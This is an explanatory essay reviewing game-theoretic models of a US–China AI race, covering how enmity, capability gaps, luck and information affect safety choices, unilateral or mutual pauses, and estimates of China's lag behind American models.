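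In most newer models of competition between companies, more competitors mean more danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that adding laboratories makes each one move faster if the total danger at a given pace stays the same. If each new laboratory adds its own danger, each may slow down, but the total risk still rises in Gan's worked cases.

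Gan also separates two motives for cutting safety that Armstrong and colleagues combine. A competitor wants the prize, and much of the harm would fall on others. In his main example, three companies race through a dangerous period in 18 months, whereas a common rule would extend it to 69 months. If he removes the contest for the prize before the other motive, over 90 per cent of the difference in catastrophe risk disappears. When he averages over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the difference. He assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25 per cent, the contest's average share falls to 44 per cent. The contest matters in both cases, but less hostile states would still have a reason to underweight the harm to others.

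### When a laggard deploys too early

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a state has no time to wait and learn. Stafford and colleagues add this option in a working paper, still marked preliminary, that deals explicitly with states. Each of two states has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, which both can see. In every period, a state may wait or deploy the technology, including a less capable version than its knowledge allows. At the end of the period, each state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up.

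A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger. Below level 3, the most capable version a state can build carries a high risk of disaster, δ₀. A version one level less capable carries a lower risk, δ₁, because the state understands it better. Deployment can also fail harmlessly, and the race then continues. More capable versions fail this way less often. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 after a disaster. Adding 1 to each payoff gives the payoffs of the earlier model.

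Consider a laggard at level 1 whose rival is at level 2. To simplify their model, suppose that the laggard will certainly lose if it waits, and that it has one chance to deploy, with probability w of winning and d of disaster. If neither happens, it loses. Waiting yields −e and deploying yields −d − (1 − w − d)e, so deploying is better if

e(w + d) > d.

With a 10 per cent risk of disaster, a laggard with a 1 per cent chance of winning deploys only if e is above 0.91. The threshold falls to 0.67 if its chance of winning is 5 per cent, to 0.4 if it is 15 per cent, and to 0.25 if it is 30 per cent. Hostility and capability can therefore substitute for each other, but a very weak laggard has little reason to gamble even against a rival it fears.

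The full model has the same structure. Let h be the probability that deploying a level-1 version settles the race, through either victory or disaster. The behaviour of the two states depends on e × h:

- If e × h is high, the laggard deploys at once, at the high risk δ₀. If it caught up, it could deploy an equally capable version at the lower risk δ₁, so a close race is safer than one with a gap.
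- If e × h is in a middle range, the laggard waits. Once it has caught up, both states deploy the less capable version, so a close race is more dangerous than one with a gap.
- If e × h is no more than 2δ₁, both states wait until one has mastered the technology, and there is no risk.

The last threshold comes from comparing waiting with deploying. If two tied states wait, they have equal chances, so each expects −e/2. Deploying the less capable version settles the race with probability h, which saves the state e/2, but it causes a disaster with probability δ₁. Deploying is therefore worth it only if eh/2 is greater than δ₁.

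Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern when δ₁ is low, δ₀ is moderate and knowledge grows either very slowly or very fast, and they find a similar pattern numerically under a wider range of conditions. Where the game has several equilibria, they use the least dangerous one, so the risks they report are best cases. In some equilibria the leader also takes more risk, to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

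In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader tied with its nearest rival gives up all its safety if everyone's capabilities are public. Tied states can be more careful in the model of Stafford and colleagues because neither has to win immediately. Each can hope to be the first to master a safe version of the technology, whereas a laggard expects to lose that contest. Helping a capable and hostile laggard catch up could therefore reduce the danger it poses, but so could putting it so far behind that it stops trying. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as general advice, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, lower enmity never raises the risk.

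It isn't clear which range describes China. That depends on the chance that a Chinese system behind the best American one could still give China a lasting advantage. If Fearon is right that even AGI could not give a state such an advantage over a nuclear power, that chance is tiny and China would do better to wait. A Chinese government that believed otherwise might deploy early, and so might an American one if it fell behind.

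The model also shows how safety research can backfire. In an example with low hostility (e = 0.3), suppose that deploying the most capable version carries a 21 per cent risk. Neither state then deploys anything while there is a gap between them, and the overall risk of disaster is about 4 per cent. If research reduces the risk of the most capable version to 16 per cent, both states deploy it immediately, and the overall risk rises to about 17 per cent. Economists call it risk compensation when people take more chances because an activity has become safer. Reducing the danger further would eventually bring the overall risk back down. Modest safety improvements are more likely to help when the states are very hostile, because they would deploy anyway.

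### How much depends on the assumptions

Both models assume that no state would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues allow e to reach 1, where a disaster and a rival's victory are equally bad, but do not consider higher values. If no state knows any capability, including its own, their formula still works above 1. With e = 2 and μ = 1, two states would each choose safety of 0.25, and the risk of disaster would be 75 per cent. If every state knows all capabilities, raising e above 1 changes nothing, because the runner-up is already willing to give up all its safety at e = 1.

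Leaders can take frightening risks without having such extreme preferences. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that China or the United States might risk nuclear war to stop the other from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. But a state that accepts a 30 per cent risk of disaster to avoid certain defeat shows only that its e is at least 0.3.

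The cap also holds when the catastrophe is worse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets the cost of a catastrophe, C, exceed the value of a safe victory, and presents this as a departure from the earlier model. If W is the winner's advantage in the paper's units, this is the same as setting enmity, e, to W/(1 + C), so a worse catastrophe is equivalent to lower enmity.

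The assumption that only the winner's safety matters is harder to defend. It makes sense if the first powerful AI lets its owner stop everyone else. Otherwise, the loser may finish its own system, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge of their own model. Two states that each chose safety of 0.5 would then face a 75 per cent chance of at least one disaster instead of 50 per cent, provided the failures were independent. But a victory that cannot stop the rival is worth less, so the states would have less reason to cut safety. We cannot tell from the model which effect is larger. Some accidents harm only the state that deploys the technology, and Stafford and colleagues find that their main results hold in that case too.

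Because the players choose only once and at the same time, they also cannot watch a rival and respond, which can make the race look more hopeless than it is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their pace over time. If neither is ahead, both pause as long as their systems are not too far ahead of what safety research can handle, and race beyond that point. Early restraint might therefore last even where a one-shot model predicts none.

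Finally, safety does not always slow a developer down. A commenter on *AI arms race*, Armstrong's post about the paper, argued that developers need some safety for their systems to be useful at all. An army has little use for a drone that attacks its own side. Suppose that only precautions beyond s = 0.6 slow a developer down. No state would then go below 0.6, because doing so would add danger without improving its chance of winning. With two states and μ and e both at 1, the risk would be 40 per cent instead of 50 when neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. The race would affect only the precautions that slow development, but those may include the ones that matter most for preventing loss of control, such as months of testing before a system is used.

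Competition can also slow deployment. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that a firm may hold back deployment to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense. A state could do the same if being second were not too great a disadvantage and the rival's experiment did not harm it as well.

A state that slows down gains safety only if it uses the extra time to make its systems safer. In Gan's model, delay helps because safety research continues, but it also means more months of exposure to systems that are already dangerous. If the danger comes only from having such systems in use, and safety knowledge does not grow, a slower race adds to the total risk.

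## When pausing is in a state's own interest

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists the political strategist Steve Bannon as a signatory. In a poll the institute released at the same time, 64 per cent of Americans wanted developers to wait for scientific agreement, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026).

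Most critics called the ban unworkable. They argued that each country would gain by continuing development no matter what the other did, which would make the race a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues tested that argument in a May 2026 preprint. They conclude that a pause can be in a state's own interest if its leaders think that losing control of superintelligence would be bad enough. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the institute that launched the Statement.

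### The choice between racing and pausing

Two states each choose once whether to pause or race. A state that pauses has a safety level s of 1, so it never causes a catastrophe. A state that races has s = 0.85, so it has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's safety matters, and a state gains speed by giving up safety. Unlike in that model, luck also affects who wins, and a state cannot choose an intermediate safety level.

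A safe victory is worth 1, a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. W is the winner's advantage. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is the capability gap and σ is what Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty. Equal states each win half the time. With σ = 0.1, a leader with a gap of 0.2 wins 88 per cent of the time.

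Racing alone is equivalent to having 1 − s more capability. The boost from racing is

B = (1 − s)/σ,

and it multiplies a state's odds of winning (its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) by e^B. With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5 and the odds rise about 4.5 times. A state that would have won half the time now wins 82 per cent of the time.

The expected payoff of a state with safety sᵢ, facing a rival with safety sⱼ, is

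EU = P(win) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(lose) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C].

### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Suppose first that the rival pauses. Let p be a state's chance of winning if it pauses too, and r its chance if it races. The formula then gives:

- Pausing: 1 − W + pW
- Racing: 1 − W + r[W − (1 − s)(1 + C)]

Pausing is at least as good if pW ≥ r[W − (1 − s)(1 + C)]. Dividing by r and rearranging gives

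(1 − s)(1 + C) ≥ W(1 − p/r).

The left side is the risk that a racing winner takes, multiplied by what it would lose in a catastrophe. On the right, 1 − p/r is the share of its victories that it owes to racing. The boost formula makes that share equal to (1 − p)(1 − e^(−B)), so the state pauses if

C ≥ W(1 − p)(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1.

Roussel and colleagues call this the cooperation threshold. The same comparison against a rival that races gives the unilateral threshold:

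C ≥ sW(1 − p)(e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

For two equal states with W = 1, which makes a safe defeat worth 0, the cooperation threshold is about 1.6 and the unilateral threshold about 8.9. A state will therefore join a pause if the gap between defeat and catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat, but it will pause while its rival races only if that ratio is at least about 8.9.

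### Four worlds

These thresholds produce four possible situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds:

- **Preemption:** both states race. Equal states do this if C is below about 1.6.
- **Trust:** each state pauses if it expects the other to, and races otherwise. For equal states this is the range from 1.6 to 8.9.
- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause, and neither needs reassurance from the other. Equal states reach this point above 8.9.
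- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races. With a gap of 0.2, this happens if C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Below that range both race, and above it both pause.

Within the trust range, how sure a state must be that its rival will pause varies widely. At C = 2, a state gets 0.50 from a mutual pause and 0.45 from racing alone, so it gains little by cooperating. If the rival races, the state gets 0.13 by racing too and −0.06 by pausing. It should therefore pause only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that its rival will. At C = 5, that threshold falls to 20 per cent, so a modest agreement might be enough there but not at C = 2.

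A capability gap makes a mutual pause harder to reach but easier to keep. With a gap of 0.2, the laggard will join a pause only if C is at least 3.6, compared with 1.6 for equal states. At that level the leader would pause whatever the laggard did, so the laggard does not have to trust it. With these values of s, W and σ, the trust range disappears once the gap exceeds about 0.13.

In the Subversion world, the laggard is the obstacle to a joint pause because it has much less to gain from one than the leader does. At a gap of 0.2, the laggard wins only 12 per cent of the time if both states pause, but 38 per cent if it races while the leader pauses. A pause by the leader alone reduces the overall risk of catastrophe to about 6 per cent, from 15 per cent if both race.

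It is hard to say where the United States and China fall on this scale. The capability gap is meant to combine computing power, research progress and economic output, and analysts disagree even about computing power. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. 80,000 Hours estimated a ratio of about sixteen to one.

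### A smaller prize and more luck

The next table shows what the formulas give for a smaller winner's advantage and for greater uncertainty. Between the two values for equal states, the outcome depends on trust. Between the two values for a gap of 0.2, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

| W | σ | Equal states: both race below | Equal states: both pause above | Gap of 0.2: both race below | Gap of 0.2: both pause above |
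|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

A smaller winner's advantage lowers every threshold because states have less reason to take risks to win. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that AI has no finish line and that weapons developed in one country have historically spread quickly to others able to build them, which is a reason to think that W is well below 1. If W were below about 0.39, two equal states could sustain a mutual pause even at C = 0, where a catastrophe is still worse than a safe defeat.

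Greater uncertainty also favours a pause. In the model, σ measures how much luck affects which state wins. When σ doubles to 0.2, racing alone raises a state's chance of beating an equal rival to only 68 per cent instead of 82, so it has less to gain by racing. Roussel and colleagues attribute this effect to doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of the two states always builds it in their formula. Including the chance that nobody could build it would require a third outcome.

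### A pause that still has a winner

If both states pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk, and the leader keeps its full advantage. Pausing here therefore means very careful development, and a halt could look quite different.

Suppose instead that a pausing state builds nothing, and that a mutual halt is worth 0.5 to each of two equal states, the same as a mutual pause in the original model. A state that races alone is now certain to win, so it gets 0.85 − 0.15C. A state will therefore join a halt only if C is above 2.3, up from 1.6. More importantly, halting no longer protects a state from a rival that races. Against such a rival, a state gets −0.15C if it halts and 0.425 − 0.15C if it races, so racing is better however bad the catastrophe would be. Safe Harmony and Subversion both disappear, leaving only a race or a trust game.

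*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post that also treats a pause as a real halt, has the same result unless catastrophe is certain. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a careful state can pause alone because it still has a chance to finish first with a safe system. In the discussion below the post, its author notes that pausing regardless of what the rival does could again be in a state's interest if the loser's AI might also cause a catastrophe, because a second racer would then add to the danger.

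Which version of the model fits the Statement depends on how long the ban would last. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures and denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", as Hardin reports. If researchers could meet that requirement fairly soon, the original model is a reasonable approximation. Otherwise, both governments would face a lasting halt and might value it quite differently.

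Allowing only two levels of safety also makes a pause look more stable than it might be. Roussel and colleagues defend this restriction as closer to how governments decide, although they suggest adding a middle option in later work. If two states are equal and C = 2, a state that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.95 while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to 62 per cent and its payoff from 0.50 to 0.53. Cutting safety to 0.85 would instead lower its payoff to 0.45. A state that would never openly abandon a pause may therefore still want to cheat a little. Complete safety is stable against such small cuts only if C is at least 4.

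### Where the 15 per cent comes from

Roussel and colleagues use surveys of AI researchers to estimate the risk from racing. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 per cent. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 per cent. The Korea Times reports that Geoffrey Hinton sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years.

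A figure of 15 per cent is within the range of these answers, but the surveys did not measure the extra risk a state creates by racing when it could have paused, which is the quantity the model needs. A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 15 per cent may think that careful development would be nearly as dangerous, or that most of the risk comes from haste.

The thresholds are sensitive to the level of risk. If racing gave the same boost as before but carried only a 5 per cent risk, two equal states would race below C = 6.8 and pause unconditionally only above C = 32. At 30 per cent, the thresholds would be 0.3 and 3.1.

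The model's own formula behaves less intuitively, because a riskier race is also faster. If s falls to 0.7, the cooperation threshold drops to 0.6 but the unilateral threshold rises to 21. Doubling the danger of racing would thus make a state more willing to join a pause but less willing to pause alone. That may be right if the added danger comes from dropping precautions that slow development, but it is wrong if researchers discover that existing methods are more dangerous than they thought.

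### Do governments fear catastrophe more than they did?

Leaders act on the harm they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived harm is rising. They cite a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which received more than 30,000 signatures. In a YouGov poll that year, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction. President Joe Biden then signed an executive order on AI safety, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Britain's Bletchley Park, and several governments set up safety institutes.

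This is good evidence that the subject became politically important in 2023 and 2024, but weaker evidence of a trend in C. The cited polls asked different questions, so they can't show a change over time, and concern about extinction could mean that people think it more likely rather than worse. The public also doesn't decide whether to pause.

Government statements in 2026 both dismiss and acknowledge the dangers of AI. Trump dismissed warnings of catastrophe, and China's foreign ministry accused those calling for a slowdown of fearmongering. Yet China's internet regulator had updated its safety framework, which stresses the need to watch for AI moving beyond human control, as Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports. In November Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good" but added that "we have to be careful", as VOA reports. A government can worry about losing control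 of AI and still consider it more dangerous to fall behind a rival.

Rendall and colleagues quote a warning about this from *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who thought this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. With W = 1, someone who really preferred catastrophe to defeat would have a C below zero, far from any of the thresholds for equal states.

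### Would a state race anyway?

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, objected to a bill to ban superintelligence, arguing that China would not stop just because the United States did (*Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness*, ITIF, 2026). According to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, made a similar argument against a moratorium.

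Supporters of a pause usually answer that they want both countries to stop. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which asks for a treaty that includes China. Another group, ControlAI, explains in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that it wants a verified ban covering every developer in the world. These proposals answer the charge that supporters would disarm America alone, but they do not show that China would agree. Castro could be right that China would race if the United States paused. In the model, that would mean China sees a low C, or is far enough behind to need a higher C before it would pause.

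Hunter Ash, a critic quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, thinks the problem is that a country would have no way to retaliate. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them and threaten to fire back if attacked. If AGI takes effect as soon as somebody builds it, a country that held back could not respond in time. Ash concludes that a pause makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent. Like other arguments from the fear of losing, this is a strong argument against pausing alone, but it gives a state no reason to race a rival that it knows has paused.

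Leopold Aschenbrenner goes further and doubts that any such agreement would last. He argues that governments that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also understand its military value, so each would be tempted to break out of the agreement and would expect the other to do so. This argument is most convincing when C is only slightly above the cooperation threshold, because a state must then be very confident that its rival will cooperate before doing so itself. At higher values of C, understanding the technology makes breaking out less attractive. His argument therefore depends on leaders learning more about the technology's military value than about its danger.

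He would rather have the United States build a lead and "cash in" part of it to work on safety. In the Subversion world, a leader far enough ahead does better by pausing even if the laggard races, which gives this plan some support. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan also requires China not to attack first and the US government to care about alignment when the time comes. They see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration.

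A commenter on the blog post raises a different doubt, about leaders' personal interests. A leader who expected superintelligence to end ageing might see winning as the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely. That would increase the value of winning and so reduce C, which is measured relative to that value. The post's author replies that most government decision-makers aren't thinking about life extension.

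The laggard's position in the model helps explain Chinese resistance to a slowdown. A mutual pause would leave the laggard behind with a small chance of winning, and Amodei called for a global slowdown while also urging continued restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. China's Global Times dismissed his essay as a plan for containment. Lizzi C. Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society, asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States also limited China's computing power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). A laggard that expects the leader to use a pause to stay ahead will join only if it fears catastrophe more or receives a share of the benefits.

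## What each side knows about the other's progress

Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know the size of the capability gap. Real governments must estimate it, and a bad estimate can lead them to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Armstrong and colleagues found that states are safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, and that learning more usually adds to the danger. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to that model and reaches a more mixed result.

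### How luck changes the race

The rules and payoffs are those of the earlier model with two states. A state's performance is its capability, which is at most μ, minus its level of safety s, and e again stands for enmity. The new element is that the better performer doesn't always win. If it is ahead by g, it wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(−mg)),

where exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness, or how reliably better performance brings victory. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 2, 73 per cent if m is 10 and 99 per cent if m is 50. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues m is infinite, so the slightest lead is enough. Roussel and colleagues use the same formula with 1/σ in place of m, so their main example has a decisiveness of 10.

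Decisiveness tends to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. It then increased spending enormously, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that it also gave safety less weight.

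### Close rivals and distant ones

Suppose two states know that they are exactly level. If one cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and each extra win is worth se to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = 2/(em).

When enmity (e) is 0.9, states with equal capability choose complete safety if m is 2, but a safety level of only 0.44 if m is 5 and 0.22 if m is 10. The next table, calculated from the model's equilibrium conditions, gives the risk of disaster at the same enmity when both states know the gap in capability.

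| Decisiveness | No gap | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 56% | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 78% | 53% | 9% |
| Infinite | 100% | 44% | 0% |

Learning about each other's progress therefore leads states to compete less if they are far apart, but to cut safety sharply if they are close, unless luck matters so much that cutting safety hardly improves their chances of winning.

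Emery-Xu and colleagues write that public knowledge stops weak laggards from cutting corners on safety. But when enmity is high, most of the extra caution comes from the leader. With a gap of 1 and m at 10, the leader chooses safety of 0.99 and the laggard only 0.21. The risk is low because the laggard wins only one race in ten. A less hostile laggard is more careful. If m is infinite, the laggard's safety is 1 − e times the leader's.

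Before the states learn the gap, nobody can say which effect will apply, so the overall risk is an average over all possible gaps. The following figures are approximate values calculated from the formulas in Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper, using its main example, in which μ is 1.44 and e is 0.9.

| Decisiveness | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
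| 2 | 0% | 10% | 4% |
| 5 | 1% | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | 11% | 47% | 52% |
| Infinite | 20% | 49% | 49% |

In this example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. A larger role for luck mainly discourages risk-taking by states that know they are level, because a small cut in safety no longer gives them much of an advantage. A weak state that knows only its own capability is slower to change, since it still expects to lose unless it takes risks.

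The difference from the earlier finding comes mainly from the assumption that the better performer always wins, which makes a known tie as dangerous as possible. Even so, switching between private and public knowledge changes the risk by at most about six percentage points in this example, while raising m from 2 to 10 adds at least 37 points in either case. Complete ignorance is much safer than both, but governments can hardly avoid knowing what their own laboratories can do.

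Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that only the winner's safety matters. When Emery-Xu and colleagues include the loser's safety too, the race becomes more dangerous whatever the states know. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability and m is infinite, giving both states' safety equal weight raises the risk from 20 to 56 per cent. Caution still reduces a state's performance just as much, but it now has less effect on whether a disaster happens.

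### Misjudged rivals

States in this model can be ignorant but are never mistaken. The two best-known historical cases involve mistakes.

During the Second World War, the United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would get one first. The physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, but some of them stayed worried until the first test in July 1945. Germany had surrendered two months earlier without coming close to a bomb. Albert Einstein later said that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" had he known that the Germans would fail.

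The missile gap of the late 1950s began when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev falsely boasted in October 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. When Washington learned the truth in 1961, the Soviet Union had four and the United States had 40. Khrushchev had hoped his boast would make the Americans give up, but it led them to build faster. The United States kept building even after the estimate was corrected, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

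Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a case of private information, in which a state that believes it is weak takes more risk. That description fits only loosely, because the Americans had a false estimate rather than no estimate. But the model's formulas can be used to calculate how much a false estimate might raise the risk. Suppose m is 10, e is 0.9 and one state is ahead by 1. The risk is 9 per cent if both states know this, but 78 per cent if both wrongly think they are level, because each then chooses safety of 0.22.

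The opposite mistake is just as dangerous. If the two states are level but both think one is ahead by 1, the supposed leader is very careful and the supposed laggard is reckless. The supposed laggard then nearly always wins, and the risk is 79 per cent. Overstating a lead to calm a government could therefore backfire.

### How far behind is China?

Chinese developers' progress is easier to estimate than Soviet progress was under Khrushchev, because they publish the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of many of their best models. Anyone with enough hardware can run and test these models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro this way. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI's tests put it about eight months behind.

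Both figures describe the same model, so most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44 and 78. Developers can train a model on public questions or choose to report the tests it does well on. SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a small project, found that the scores developers reported were about five points too high, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies.

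Small percentage gaps can also hide large differences in ability. Bloomberg Intelligence put China's deficit at 3 per cent in October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The 3 per cent figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one set of tests, LiveBench. The Next Web (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index had found a gap of 2.7 per cent in April. Scores bunch together when the best models can already answer most of the questions. CAISI's combined measure, which adjusts for the difficulty of each task, gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

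Estimates in months agree better:

- Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14.
- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, roughly matched an American model from the previous December. In cybersecurity it matched one from February.
- Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity.
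- Epoch AI had measured an average gap of only four months between open-weight and closed models in general capability over the first months of 2026.

Part of the remaining spread in estimates arises because developers release new models only every few weeks or months, so a trailing model rarely matches an earlier leading model exactly. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can compare the trailing model with the next better model, the next worse one or a smooth trend, and that each comparison gives a different lag in months.

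A single release can also change opinion much more than the evidence warrants. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the race as reset overnight. A week later, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in a joint British and American study of cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had fallen from third in one general ranking in July to ninth by mid-September.

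Most of these comparisons cover only models that developers have released. A company may have a better model that it has not released, and the delay before release may differ between the two countries. An open-weight model therefore shows only the minimum its maker can do. Outsiders can also infer little from it about the chips, money and data behind the next model.

Test scores also do not show how much of a laggard's capability is its own. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one, and in September three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers closely. The smaller figure better reflects what China can do today, but the larger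 one matters more for whether China could overtake a leader that slowed down, since a laggard that depends on copying has less to copy as it catches up.

Spies can learn about a rival's unreleased systems, but what they learn may also help their own side catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that espionage probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. A government that steals a rival's model weights gets a copy of the model and learns exactly how good it is.

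The size of the gap matters for policy because Dario Amodei, whom Qian quotes, thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. On that view, a president who believed DeepSeek's figure would see room to slow down by two months, while one who believed CAISI's would see room for eight. Qian doubts that better measurement would settle the matter. People who fear a Chinese victory also point to China's engineers, data and electricity, which she thinks matter less than they seem. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into computing.

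### Disclosure or secrecy

Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend openness early in a race or in a new field, when luck matters a lot. They think secrecy is safer late in a race between close and hostile rivals. They contrast two cases. After the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race. One example on each side is weak evidence, especially as South Africa's neighbours were in no position to race.

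It is also unclear which advice suits AI. Every frontier model on Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, which could mean the race is decisive or simply that the American lead is large. In the game-theoretic model, decisiveness is fixed and known to everyone, but real governments would have to guess it and might guess differently.

Supporters of disclosure can point to the missile gap, where a credible Soviet account of the country's arsenal might have prevented a build-up. But such accounts are hard to make credible. Khrushchev's boast and a developer's choice of flattering tests both suggest that outsiders should do the measuring. A former State Department official argues in Just Security that the US government could test Chinese models much faster. The official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the government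 for months.

American companies have a practical reason for secrecy, because what they show users can also help rivals. Tom's Hardware reports that they now conceal more of their models' reasoning to make distillation harder. An independent tester could still publish how capable a system is without publishing how it works, but both governments would have to trust the tester. At present, Washington can download and examine China's best open-weight models, while Beijing cannot legally test an American model that its developer has not released. Chinese planners therefore have to guess how far ahead the American laboratories are, much as American planners once guessed about Soviet missiles.

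## Races that unfold over time

In most of the models so far, each state chooses once. Real governments can see at least part of what a rival is doing and change course, so they can match its restraint or its racing. How much this helps depends on how quickly they can respond and on whether the race has an end.

### Action and reaction

The best-known early model of an arms race contains no strategy at all. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and pioneer of weather forecasting, developed it between the world wars. If x and y are the military spending of two states, then

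dx/dt = k₁y − f₁x + m₁

dy/dt = k₂x − f₂y + m₂.

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a state's spending changes. On the right side, k is how strongly the state reacts to its rival's spending, and f is how strongly the burden of its own spending holds it back. The term m is the state's standing grievance, which would make it arm even against an unarmed rival.

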